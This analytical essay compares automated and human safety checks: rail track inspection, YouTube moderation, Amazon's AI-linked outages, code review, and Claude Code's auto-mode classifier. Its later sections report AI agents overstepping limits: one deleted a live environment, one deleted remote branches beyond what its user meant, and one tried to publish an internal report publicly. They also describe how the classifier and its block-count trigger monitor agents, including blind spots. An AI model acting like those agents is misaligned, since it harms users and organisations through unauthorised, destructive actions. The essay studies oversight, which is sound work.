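The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), a union, states on its website that automated inspection can detect "only 26% of all track related defects" and that only a human can detect the other 74%. SMART-TD, which represents train crews, instead says the machines miss 73% of defect *types*, and the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, says visual inspections cover 23 types. The 26% figure probably comes from dividing the six geometry measurements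 that the FRA counts towards its trigger by those 23 types.

So the union's figure is apparently a share of the items on a list, where common and rare defects count equally. It can't be the share of defects that inspectors find. In the records BNSF submitted before it began reducing inspections under the new waiver, geometry accounted for 156 of the 7,142 defects its inspectors had found, or about 2%.

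Both sides' numbers could be correct, because a machine can find hundreds of times as many geometry defects as a person and still be unable to detect three-quarters of the defect types on the list. Neither number measures how many derailments each method prevents, as a catch rate would have to. The Federal Railroad Administration attributed between a quarter and a third of train accidents from 2001 to 2020 to track problems.

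### Tests and a lawsuit, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 the FRA let BNSF reduce visual inspections on 1,348 miles of track in and around Nebraska and Wyoming while it tested automated inspection. The agency later approved tests by five other large railroads. In January 2021 it formally exempted BNSF from the inspection schedule under a waiver that also covered the company's 4,635-mile route from Chicago to Los Angeles and back.

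Norfolk Southern has described its own test in some detail. It covered about 1,042 miles between Virginia and Ohio, with at least three automated runs every month:

| Phase | Length | Required visual inspections | Geometry defects per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3 months | Twice a week | 0.11 |
| II | 3 months | Once a week | 0.04 |
| III | 12 months | Twice a month | 0.02 |

The company says safety improved as it cut inspections, but these rates are based on small numbers of defects. With three runs a month, they amount to roughly 10 defects in the first phase, 4 in the second and 7 or 8 in the third. The drop from the first phase to the second could easily be chance, but the drop to the third probably isn't.

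But the machines ran throughout the test, and the railroad repaired what they found. That alone could explain the decline. No stretch of track kept both the machines and twice-weekly inspections, so the test cannot show whether the discarded inspections would have made the track even safer.

The FRA's own inspectors found fewer visual defects as the test went on, which is better evidence for Norfolk Southern because it suggests that other kinds of defect were not accumulating undetected. The company also reports that the share of defects found in switches and crossings rose from 75% to 89%, which it attributes to inspectors having more time to spend on them. That may be right, but the share would also rise if inspectors were finding fewer defects elsewhere.

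In 2022 the FRA refused Norfolk Southern a waiver like BNSF's. It also refused to extend BNSF's waiver to another 4,717 miles, saying that a working group of railroads, unions and others was still studying the question. BNSF sued, and in March 2023 a federal appeals court held that the agency had hardly given a reason. The FRA refused the extension again that June, this time arguing that machines cannot directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, ties, joints, switches or crossings. The working group met 11 times and closed in March 2024 without reaching a consensus.

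That June the court ordered the FRA to extend the waiver. Judge Smith wrote in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2024) that the law only requires a waiver to be consistent with safety, so BNSF did not have to prove that the waiver would improve safety. One of the three judges agreed that the FRA's refusal was unlawful but thought that ordering the extension disregarded the agency's expertise.

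The court did accept the FRA's view that the comparison should be between automated inspection with full visual inspection and automated inspection with less of it, since railroads can run as many automated inspections as they like without a waiver. The tests provided little evidence for this comparison. In its decision letter on the industry's later request, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) noted that several railroads had never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during their tests.

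### The December 2025 waiver

In April 2025 the AAR asked for a waiver that any of its members could use. The FRA granted part of the request on 5 December:

| | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated inspections | At least monthly | At least monthly |
| Limit on geometry defects per 100 miles tested | 4 | 2.0 |
| Limit on severe defects per 100 miles tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |
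| Return to full visual inspection | After two consecutive months over a limit | The next inspection week |
| Time allowed to deal with a defect | 72 hours, or 48 if severe | 24 hours, or at once if severe |

The railroads wanted to free up track time for trains as well as improve safety. Norfolk Southern calculated that each patrol on a single-track line takes up time that 1.3 to 3 trains could use. Cutting patrols from eight a month to two would make room for about 8 to 18 more trains a month. Fewer patrols also expose inspectors to less danger. An industry analysis cited in Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* found that inspectors spent about a quarter less time on the track in tests with weekly inspections.

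The FRA chose weekly inspections because that was the most common frequency in the tests, and it wanted more railroads to try that schedule before considering less frequent inspections. Each railroad must submit a monthly report on its inspections, defects and derailments, which the agency will publish with its own analysis. The waiver lasts five years, and the FRA can pause it for any railroad even if that railroad has met every condition.

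### How the reversion trigger works

American track is divided into numbered classes, and higher classes allow faster trains but only smaller irregularities. Under the trigger, a defect is a geometry fault that leaves the track fit only for the speeds of a lower class. A severe defect, which the FRA calls a *multiclass drop*, lowers the track by at least two classes.

Suppose an automated run covers 500 miles and finds 11 defects:

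11 ÷ 500 × 100 = 2.2 defects per 100 miles.

This is over the limit of 2.0. The railroad must calculate the rate by the following Saturday, and from Sunday it must go back to inspecting those lines twice a week until the rate is within the limit. With 10 defects the rate would be exactly 2.0, and weekly inspections could continue. A single severe defect in 500 miles would trigger full inspection, because the rate of 0.2 is twice the limit for severe defects.

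Numbers this small vary by chance. If defects occur independently, lines that average 1.5 defects per 100 miles would exceed the limit in about one in seven 500-mile runs. A false alarm leads only to some extra inspections, so accepting a fair number of false alarms makes sense.

Railroads can choose how to group their lines for this calculation, which affects how sensitive the trigger is. Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, so a single severe defect in one pass over an average group exceeds the limit. BNSF divided nearly 24,000 miles into two groups, so an average group could have 11 severe defects in one pass without exceeding it. Larger groups are less prone to false alarms, but a bad stretch of line can go unnoticed among thousands of good miles.

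The AAR had wanted railroads to return to the ordinary inspection rules only after exceeding a limit for two consecutive months. Under its proposed schedule, inspectors would have visited the track about 4 times in those two months, compared with about 17 under the ordinary rules. The FRA rejected this because a rate above the limit already indicates that the railroad is not maintaining the track properly, and waiting would not adequately address the risk of derailment.

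What counts as a defect depends on the track's class. A railroad could therefore reduce its defect count by imposing a temporary speed limit, known as a *slow order*, just before an automated run, because the track would then only have to meet the looser standard of a lower class. The Federal Railroad Administration forbids railroads to do this across a whole stretch of line and then lift the limit without making repairs. It still encourages them to slow trains on track they know to be bad, provided the limit stays until they have fixed it.

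The trigger's main weakness is that it counts only geometry defects found by machine. If weekly inspections let more loose joints or rotten ties go unnoticed, the rate might not change until the rails began to move. Railroads must report the defects their inspectors find, but no number of those defects automatically restores the second weekly inspection. BNSF's 2021 waiver included a measure of visual defects, but such a measure is hard to interpret because halving the inspections may itself reduce the number of defects found. The FRA could avoid this problem by regularly sending its own inspectors over the same track, as it did at the start of each test. It has reserved the right to pause the waiver if its inspectors' findings differ significantly from the railroad's.

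Even for geometry, the limit is loose for a railroad with good track. CSX's automated runs in April 2026 found 60 defects in 26,730 miles, or 0.22 per 100 miles. That rate could rise almost ninefold before full inspections resumed.

### The first results

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026. BNSF followed on 5 April in the southern half of its network, with the northern half due to start in July, and Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* reports that CSX joined in July and Norfolk Southern in August. BMWED has summarised some of the records that the first three railroads submitted:

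| Railroad and period | Defects found by inspectors | Of which geometry | Defects found by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before the waiver | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before the waiver | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX, April, before the waiver | 252 | 0 | 60 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | Not given | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | Not given | 90 |

The BMWED union says in *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) that inspectors found 7.9 times as many defects as the machines in the first month. Its totals, 3,573 and 454, are higher than the sums of its figures for the two railroads. The comparison also has the opposite flaw to BNSF's ratio of 454 to 1, because it includes everything an inspector can find but only the few things the machines measure.

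Like-for-like comparisons show a much smaller gap between machines and inspectors. Before the waiver, BNSF's machines found 4.6 times as many geometry defects as its inspectors did, and Union Pacific's found about twice as many. However, BNSF's inspectors reported at least 42 severe geometry defects, while its machines reported 10. These counts aren't adjusted for the miles each method covered, and inspectors may have been following up on earlier automated runs. Still, they make it hard to argue that inspectors contribute almost nothing to finding geometry defects.

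The machines may also raise false alarms. According to BMWED, CSX officials said that inspectors could not find 33% of the machine-reported defects they were sent to verify. Some of these may have been real faults that appear only under the weight of a train.

In September, Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reported that machines had found more than 200 geometry defects on the waiver routes since March, five times as many as visual inspections had. The company said 96% of the defects inspectors found there could wait for routine maintenance. This is a fair reply to the union's raw totals, but the remaining 4% matter, and many of those may be kinds the machines don't measure.

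Union Pacific also reported no derailments caused by track on those routes. BMWED had counted three derailments there in just over a month, but both statements can be true because derailments can have causes other than track. Five months on 2,200 miles is a short record, and the company said it was inspecting more than the waiver required. The FRA warns in its letter that a railroad that does not reduce its inspections cannot use its results to show that reducing them is safe.

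The union's letter says that three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit on severe defects in the first month, which should have triggered a return to twice-weekly inspections. It does not say whether they resumed. BNSF also left more than 1,000 miles untested and Union Pacific more than 100. If either railroad had reduced visual inspections on those miles, it would have done so without carrying out the automated tests.

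Restoring full inspection within a week also requires enough inspectors who know the line. Roy Morrison, the union's safety director, said in the Associated Press story carried by The Hill that someone who covers a line twice a week "knows that track inside out" and may sense a defect before identifying it. If railroads cut staff to match the lighter schedule, they may be unable to revert when the trigger is met. A bill before Congress, the Secure Tracks Act, would avoid this by again requiring twice-weekly visual inspection.

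The derailments around Altoona, Pennsylvania, that have drawn attention to the waiver are poor evidence against it. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (2026) reported that the derailment on 1 December was the fifth of the year on Norfolk Southern's tracks in the county and the 20th since 2014. The waiver has covered the line since 2 August, and two of the year's first four derailments happened before that. In Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), published in October, the company said it had not reduced visual inspections in the area and was using the machines only to supplement them. If so, at least the first four derailments happened before any reduction in visual inspections.

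## Human review at YouTube and Amazon

YouTube lost much of its human review in March 2020 and began restoring it about six months later. It still had people to do the work, unlike a railroad that has laid off its track inspectors. After a series of outages, Amazon was reportedly adding human approval for changes that engineers make with AI. This would be harder than restoring review at YouTube, because AI was also multiplying the number of changes to approve. Amazon denies that it introduced any such rule.

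### YouTube in the spring of 2020

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules, and people to decide whether they do. When the pandemic began, YouTube sent home many of its roughly 10,000 reviewers, according to Tubefilter, an online video trade site. Nobody had judged the software reliable enough to work alone, and YouTube conceded in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that its decisions were sometimes less accurate than a person's.

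YouTube considered removing only as many videos as its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. It chose instead to let the software remove videos unchecked, knowing that some of them would be innocent. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
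|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | About 160,000 |
| Share of appeals upheld | 25% | About 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube said removals had more than doubled, but the figures show an increase of 87%. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports almost 9 million removals in the same quarter of 2019, which makes the increase over a year only about 27%. The 87% is measured from the first quarter of 2020, which is an imperfect baseline because reviewers had already started going home in March.

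YouTube's case has a more serious flaw as an experiment in removing human review. The company took away the reviewers and set its software to flag content more broadly at the same time. Some of the extra mistakes came from the broader flagging, and the totals can't show how many.

### What appeals leave out

The 160,000 reinstated videos are closer to a minimum for wrongful removals, because appeals reveal only the errors that somebody contests. People appealed against fewer than 3% of removals in both quarters. Half of the contested removals in the second quarter were wrong, but that rate is a poor guide to the rest, because people who believe they broke no rule are more likely to appeal. Applied to all removals that quarter, it would mean that YouTube wrongly took down more than 5 million videos.

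The true number was probably well above that minimum. YouTube says that in an ordinary quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos the software has flagged. If the software removed a modest fraction of such videos in the spring of 2020, wrongful removals would far exceed 160,000. YouTube had also mostly stopped giving videos that no person had reviewed strikes, which are penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel. This was a sensible way to limit the harm, but it gave people less reason to appeal.

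The appeals figures don't measure the opposite error, which is leaving a harmful video up. Google (2022), which owns YouTube, also publishes the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. This was 0.10% to 0.11% between July and September 2022. A programme needs both measures, because it could improve its appeals figures by removing almost nothing, or reduce harmful views by removing almost everything.

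Reviewers mainly guard against wrongful removals, since much of their work is checking what the software has already flagged. They presumably catch almost none of the harmful videos that nobody flags. So YouTube's choice makes sense if a harmful video does much more damage than a wrongful removal, and the company evidently thought this was true for child safety.

### Why the reviewers could come back

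In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that more reviewers were returning. He said people make more nuanced decisions than machines about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice As Many Videos Between April and June* reported that people would again make the final decisions on removals. It is unclear how many had returned by then.

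Restoring human review was easier than restoring LORAN-C or celestial navigation for several reasons. The reviewers had been away for only months, so their skills had little time to fade. The pandemic had sent them home, so managers could bring them back without admitting to a bad decision. YouTube also needed the reviewers' decisions to train its software. Finally, evidence of trouble appeared within a quarter, whereas interval cancers in a breast screening programme can take up to two years to appear.

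The software still kept a large part of the job. In April 2020, York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* that moderation by software during the pandemic had to be temporary. In 2026 they titled an article *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

According to YouTube's current help page, its software acts alone when it is highly confident that a video breaks the rules. In most cases it sends the video to a trained reviewer before anything happens, and a person reviews every appeal. This resembles the sorting in the Swedish breast screening trial, except that nobody looks at the confident cases unless the owner appeals. YouTube is also testing a way for channels to edit or delete videos that may violate its spam policy (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube is testing new fixes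 for spam violations*).

### The Kiro outage

Amazon's case is harder to establish because most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents and the company's rebuttals. By the end of 2025 Amazon was pushing its engineers to use AI. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a goal of 80% weekly use, which managers tracked closely.

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on (CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). One of the newspaper's four sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim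 an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. A senior AWS employee said this had happened at least twice.

Amazon attributed the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the outage affected only a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. Tech Brew reported in *A vibe check for AI coding* that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours", which by Amazon's account greatly exaggerates the damage.

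The two explanations of the cause are compatible, since an agent could have deleted the environment and badly set permissions could have allowed it to. Amazon argued correctly that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, but this leaves out the engineer's judgement. Overly broad permissions do less harm when the engineer who holds them knows not to delete a live system. An agent given the same permissions may lack that judgement, in which case the organisation loses a safeguard without having decided to remove it.

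Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is the one new human check that the company itself confirms.

### The March outages and the reported sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. During the worst, which lasted six hours, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, wrote to staff that its availability "has not been good recently".

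A briefing note for Amazon's weekly operations meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the note linked the incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other causes, and to uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, but the deletion could have been made either to hide an embarrassing cause or to correct a wrong one.

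The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve any change they made with AI. Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement (Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*). Amazon added in its own post that the newspaper had corrected some of its original claims.

| Question | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the December outage? | Kiro deleted and re-created an environment | Misconfigured access controls |
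| Was there a second AWS outage involving AI? | Yes | No |
| What part did AI play in the March incidents? | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a pattern going back months | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Must senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes? | Yes, for junior and mid-level engineers | No |

Nobody disputes that the outages happened, or that in at least one of them an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintains that the real cause was a system that let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. If that is right, requiring a senior colleague's approval might not have helped much, because that colleague could have believed the same wiki. Limiting how far any single change can spread would have worked no matter who made the mistake.

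Another report, from NDTV citing Business Insider, may partly reconcile the two sides. It describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of Amazon's most critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before it went live. If that rule applied to every change, with or without AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having introduced approval requirements for people working with AI tools, while still having increased human review after the outages. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't settle whether senior engineers ever had to sign off on their juniors' AI-assisted work.

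### Twice the code for each reviewer

A review step works only if reviewers have time for it, whatever rule Amazon adopted. The best evidence on this is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double output within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, proposed code changes that normally wait for a colleague's review. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

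The company's total volume of changes grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

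Those percentages understate how much code now gets past people, because the total tripled. Combining them with the growth in volume gives roughly this picture for every 100 changes the company used to make:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

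People did more reviewing than before, including more careful reviewing, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, and approved roughly twice as many without comment. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but a reviewer whose workload has doubled has a reason to read faster.

Waiting times also suggest that human review had reached its limit. Among changes that received a comment from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours to complete before volume rose sharply, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered because the company sent fewer changes through human review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, not by reviewing faster.

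### Reverts stayed flat

None of this visibly lowered quality. The share of changes that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is real evidence for thinner review, and it has several possible explanations. Human reviewers may never have caught many of the errors that lead to reverts, the AI review tools may have caught them instead, or the code may have improved. Reverts may also be too crude a measure. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem soon and chooses to undo the change rather than patch it, and He and colleagues warn that counting reverts misses outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all changes per developer grew 1.8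 times. Without records of what each fix repaired, they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

The company apparently never measured its reviewers' catch rate, before or after, so it knows that the revert rate, a rough proxy for residual risk, stayed flat, but not how much its reviewers were contributing. Code review also teaches colleagues how a system works, as He et al. point out, and the revert rate would not show a loss of that knowledge. That loss would matter most in an outage, when someone has to repair code that no person has read.

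The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and plenty of new code, so its gains in output are probably larger than most firms would see. The study ended in April 2026, and coding and reviewing tools have changed since.

Other evidence indicates that human review is thinning at more than one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor. The rate was below 30% for a group the study calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many coding agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so part of their gap predates the agents.

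AI review tools don't seem to have reduced the strain on the people who use them. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no link between using such tools and having less trouble keeping up. That could be because the most overloaded teams adopt the tools first. The study also cites a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. StrongDM made that decision openly, whereas at the company He and colleagues studied, human review mostly thinned as the volume grew.

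### What restoring review would take

The same figures give an idea of how much more reviewing it would take to return to the old rates. With 310 changes where there used to be 100, reviewers would have to comment on about 121 to restore the old share of 39%. They were commenting on 65, so they would need to write nearly twice as many careful reviews. Just having a person look at 89% of changes again would take about 31% more reviews than they were doing.

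A senior sign-off rule of the kind reported at Amazon would concentrate this work on fewer people. In an invented example, one senior engineer approves the changes of four juniors and spends 15 minutes on each change. At 21 changes per junior a month, that takes 21 hours. At 44, it takes 44 hours, more than a quarter of the senior engineer's working time. Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, though many of those were middle managers and the reports don't give the number who reviewed code. If nobody reduced the seniors' other work, such a rule would most likely lead to many quick approvals, and the sign-off records would make it look as if the safeguard had been restored.

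Amazon's engineering leaders seem aware of the problem with counting. In October 2026 they told staff that AI would be at the centre of software engineering, and called measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" (Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). They added that these measures still track useful results fairly well for now, which may be true of output, but a review count records only that someone clicked a button.

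Restoring review selectively is more realistic. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for how thoroughly people review the rest, and track code that no person has seen. Amazon's reported reset was a cruder version of this, concentrating on 335 critical systems. The Swedish radiologists had a risk score that researchers had tested against later cancers. Software companies have little comparable evidence about which changes are dangerous, and the March incident that Amazon acknowledges began with an out-of-date wiki page.

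## Human approval of AI coding agents' actions

The sign-off rule reported at Amazon concerned finished code. *Coding agents* are AI systems that carry out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. They can do damage before any code is finished, so they often ask a person to approve each action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its agent Claude Code this way, and in 2026 it had a second AI model make most of these decisions instead. Anthropic had found that people approved nearly everything, and people in its main experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands.

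### Why the agent asked first

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, it may search the project, change several files, install a package and run the tests. It does this on the developer's own machine, often with access to passwords and company servers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace for a reviewer to find in the finished code.

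Claude Code could therefore read files freely at first but had to ask before nearly every change or command. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), developers who get such a request must assess both what the command would do and whether it fits the task they delegated. The fit can be hard to judge. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (disused versions of the code), and it started deleting branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

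Anthropic designed these prompts to catch a machine's errors, whereas the second reader of mammograms is left over from manual work. But the prompts still depend on the old assumption that a person asked to approve something will look at it.

### From prompts to a classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the replacement, *auto mode*, as an option for people who wanted to leave the agent working on a long task. Until then, their main alternative to constant prompts was a setting that skipped all permission checks.

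| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Optional preview for customers on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Planned rollout as the default in most Claude apps on those plans |

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can still switch back to manual approval.

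According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system lets file reads and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked, because a developer can inspect and undo those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a *classifier*, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier first makes a quick pass to flag anything suspicious, then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

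The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. This keeps the two somewhat independent, although both are Claude models.

Broadly, the classifier blocks actions that destroy data, send it outside the organisation, weaken security or interfere with shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and was about to publish it on a public site instead.

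After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or stops if it is running unattended. This reversion trigger works within minutes, whereas track inspectors return the following week. It has a similar blind spot, though, because it counts only blocked actions, so a classifier that let every dangerous command through would never trigger it.

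### 97% of prompts and 39% of plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, so they were clearly willing to say no. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and a user may reject one just because they would rather do the job another way. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with them than with commands, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read either.

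Users' settings are better evidence that human review was disappearing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These users had already removed the safeguard without a classifier to replace it.

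Research outside Anthropic has found similar results. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so telling people about the danger may not be enough to make them check. The sample was not representative, and people may not describe their own habits accurately.

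Some evidence from code review, rather than permission prompts, also suggests that scrutiny declines with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' contributions to open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. When the reviews were grouped by experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and comments per review fell by 22%. This larger rise may partly reflect who was in each group, because only the busiest reviewers had done enough reviews to reach the last tenth.

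Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so these reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code had improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would have been sensible.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested how many dangerous commands the permission prompts stopped. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked how the classifier handled the same commands.

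The people caught 143 and the classifier caught 937. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

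The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, and the classifier's was 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed the same. This fits research on browser warnings and security dialogues cited in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which shows that people pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly.

Part of the fall could be due to carelessness rather than tiredness. People who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so careless testers may have been more common among those who met the dangerous command late. Even fresh testers missed it about 83% of the time, so tiredness explains only a small part of the failure.

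### What a person adds to the classifier

On these numbers, replacing people with the classifier is a large improvement, but keeping both would be slightly safer. Together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%) and missed 110.

The value of a redundant check depends on how well it catches the errors that the other check misses:

added catch rate = share the classifier misses × share of those that people catch

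= 116/1,053 × 6/116 ≈ 0.6%

People caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, much as programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

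Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous and a person spends five seconds on each prompt. Without a classifier, people as attentive as the testers would stop one dangerous command for every 74,000 prompts, which would take about 100 hours. With the classifier also checking every command, they would stop one that it missed for every 1.8 million prompts, which would take about 2,400 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Only preventing a very harmful error would justify that much work.

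The benefit was small because the testers were inattentive. A reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would cut them from 116 to 58. The experiment shows that routine clicking adds almost nothing to the classifier, but not that all human review adds so little.

### An average user as the baseline

The testers worked in an artificial codebase with nothing of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with a live system that they will have to repair. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful, so it is hard to say which way the setting biased the result.

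The planted commands may have understated what a person can contribute. Users are the best judges of what they meant, but that knowledge is little help when a clearly dangerous command is swapped into a hired tester's session. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

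Anthropic's data from real use has a different weakness because it covers only sessions that its safety system had flagged. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in flagged sessions from May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't give the risk of an ordinary session. If the system had flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode.

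Users also chose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If many people do this, manual sessions will have more opportunities for serious harm than auto mode sessions, however well people review them.

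The choice of baseline matters even more. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In March, it had written that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully, and it recommended the mode mainly to people who had been skipping permission checks. Five months later, it made auto mode the default for both careful and careless users, although careful users can still opt out.

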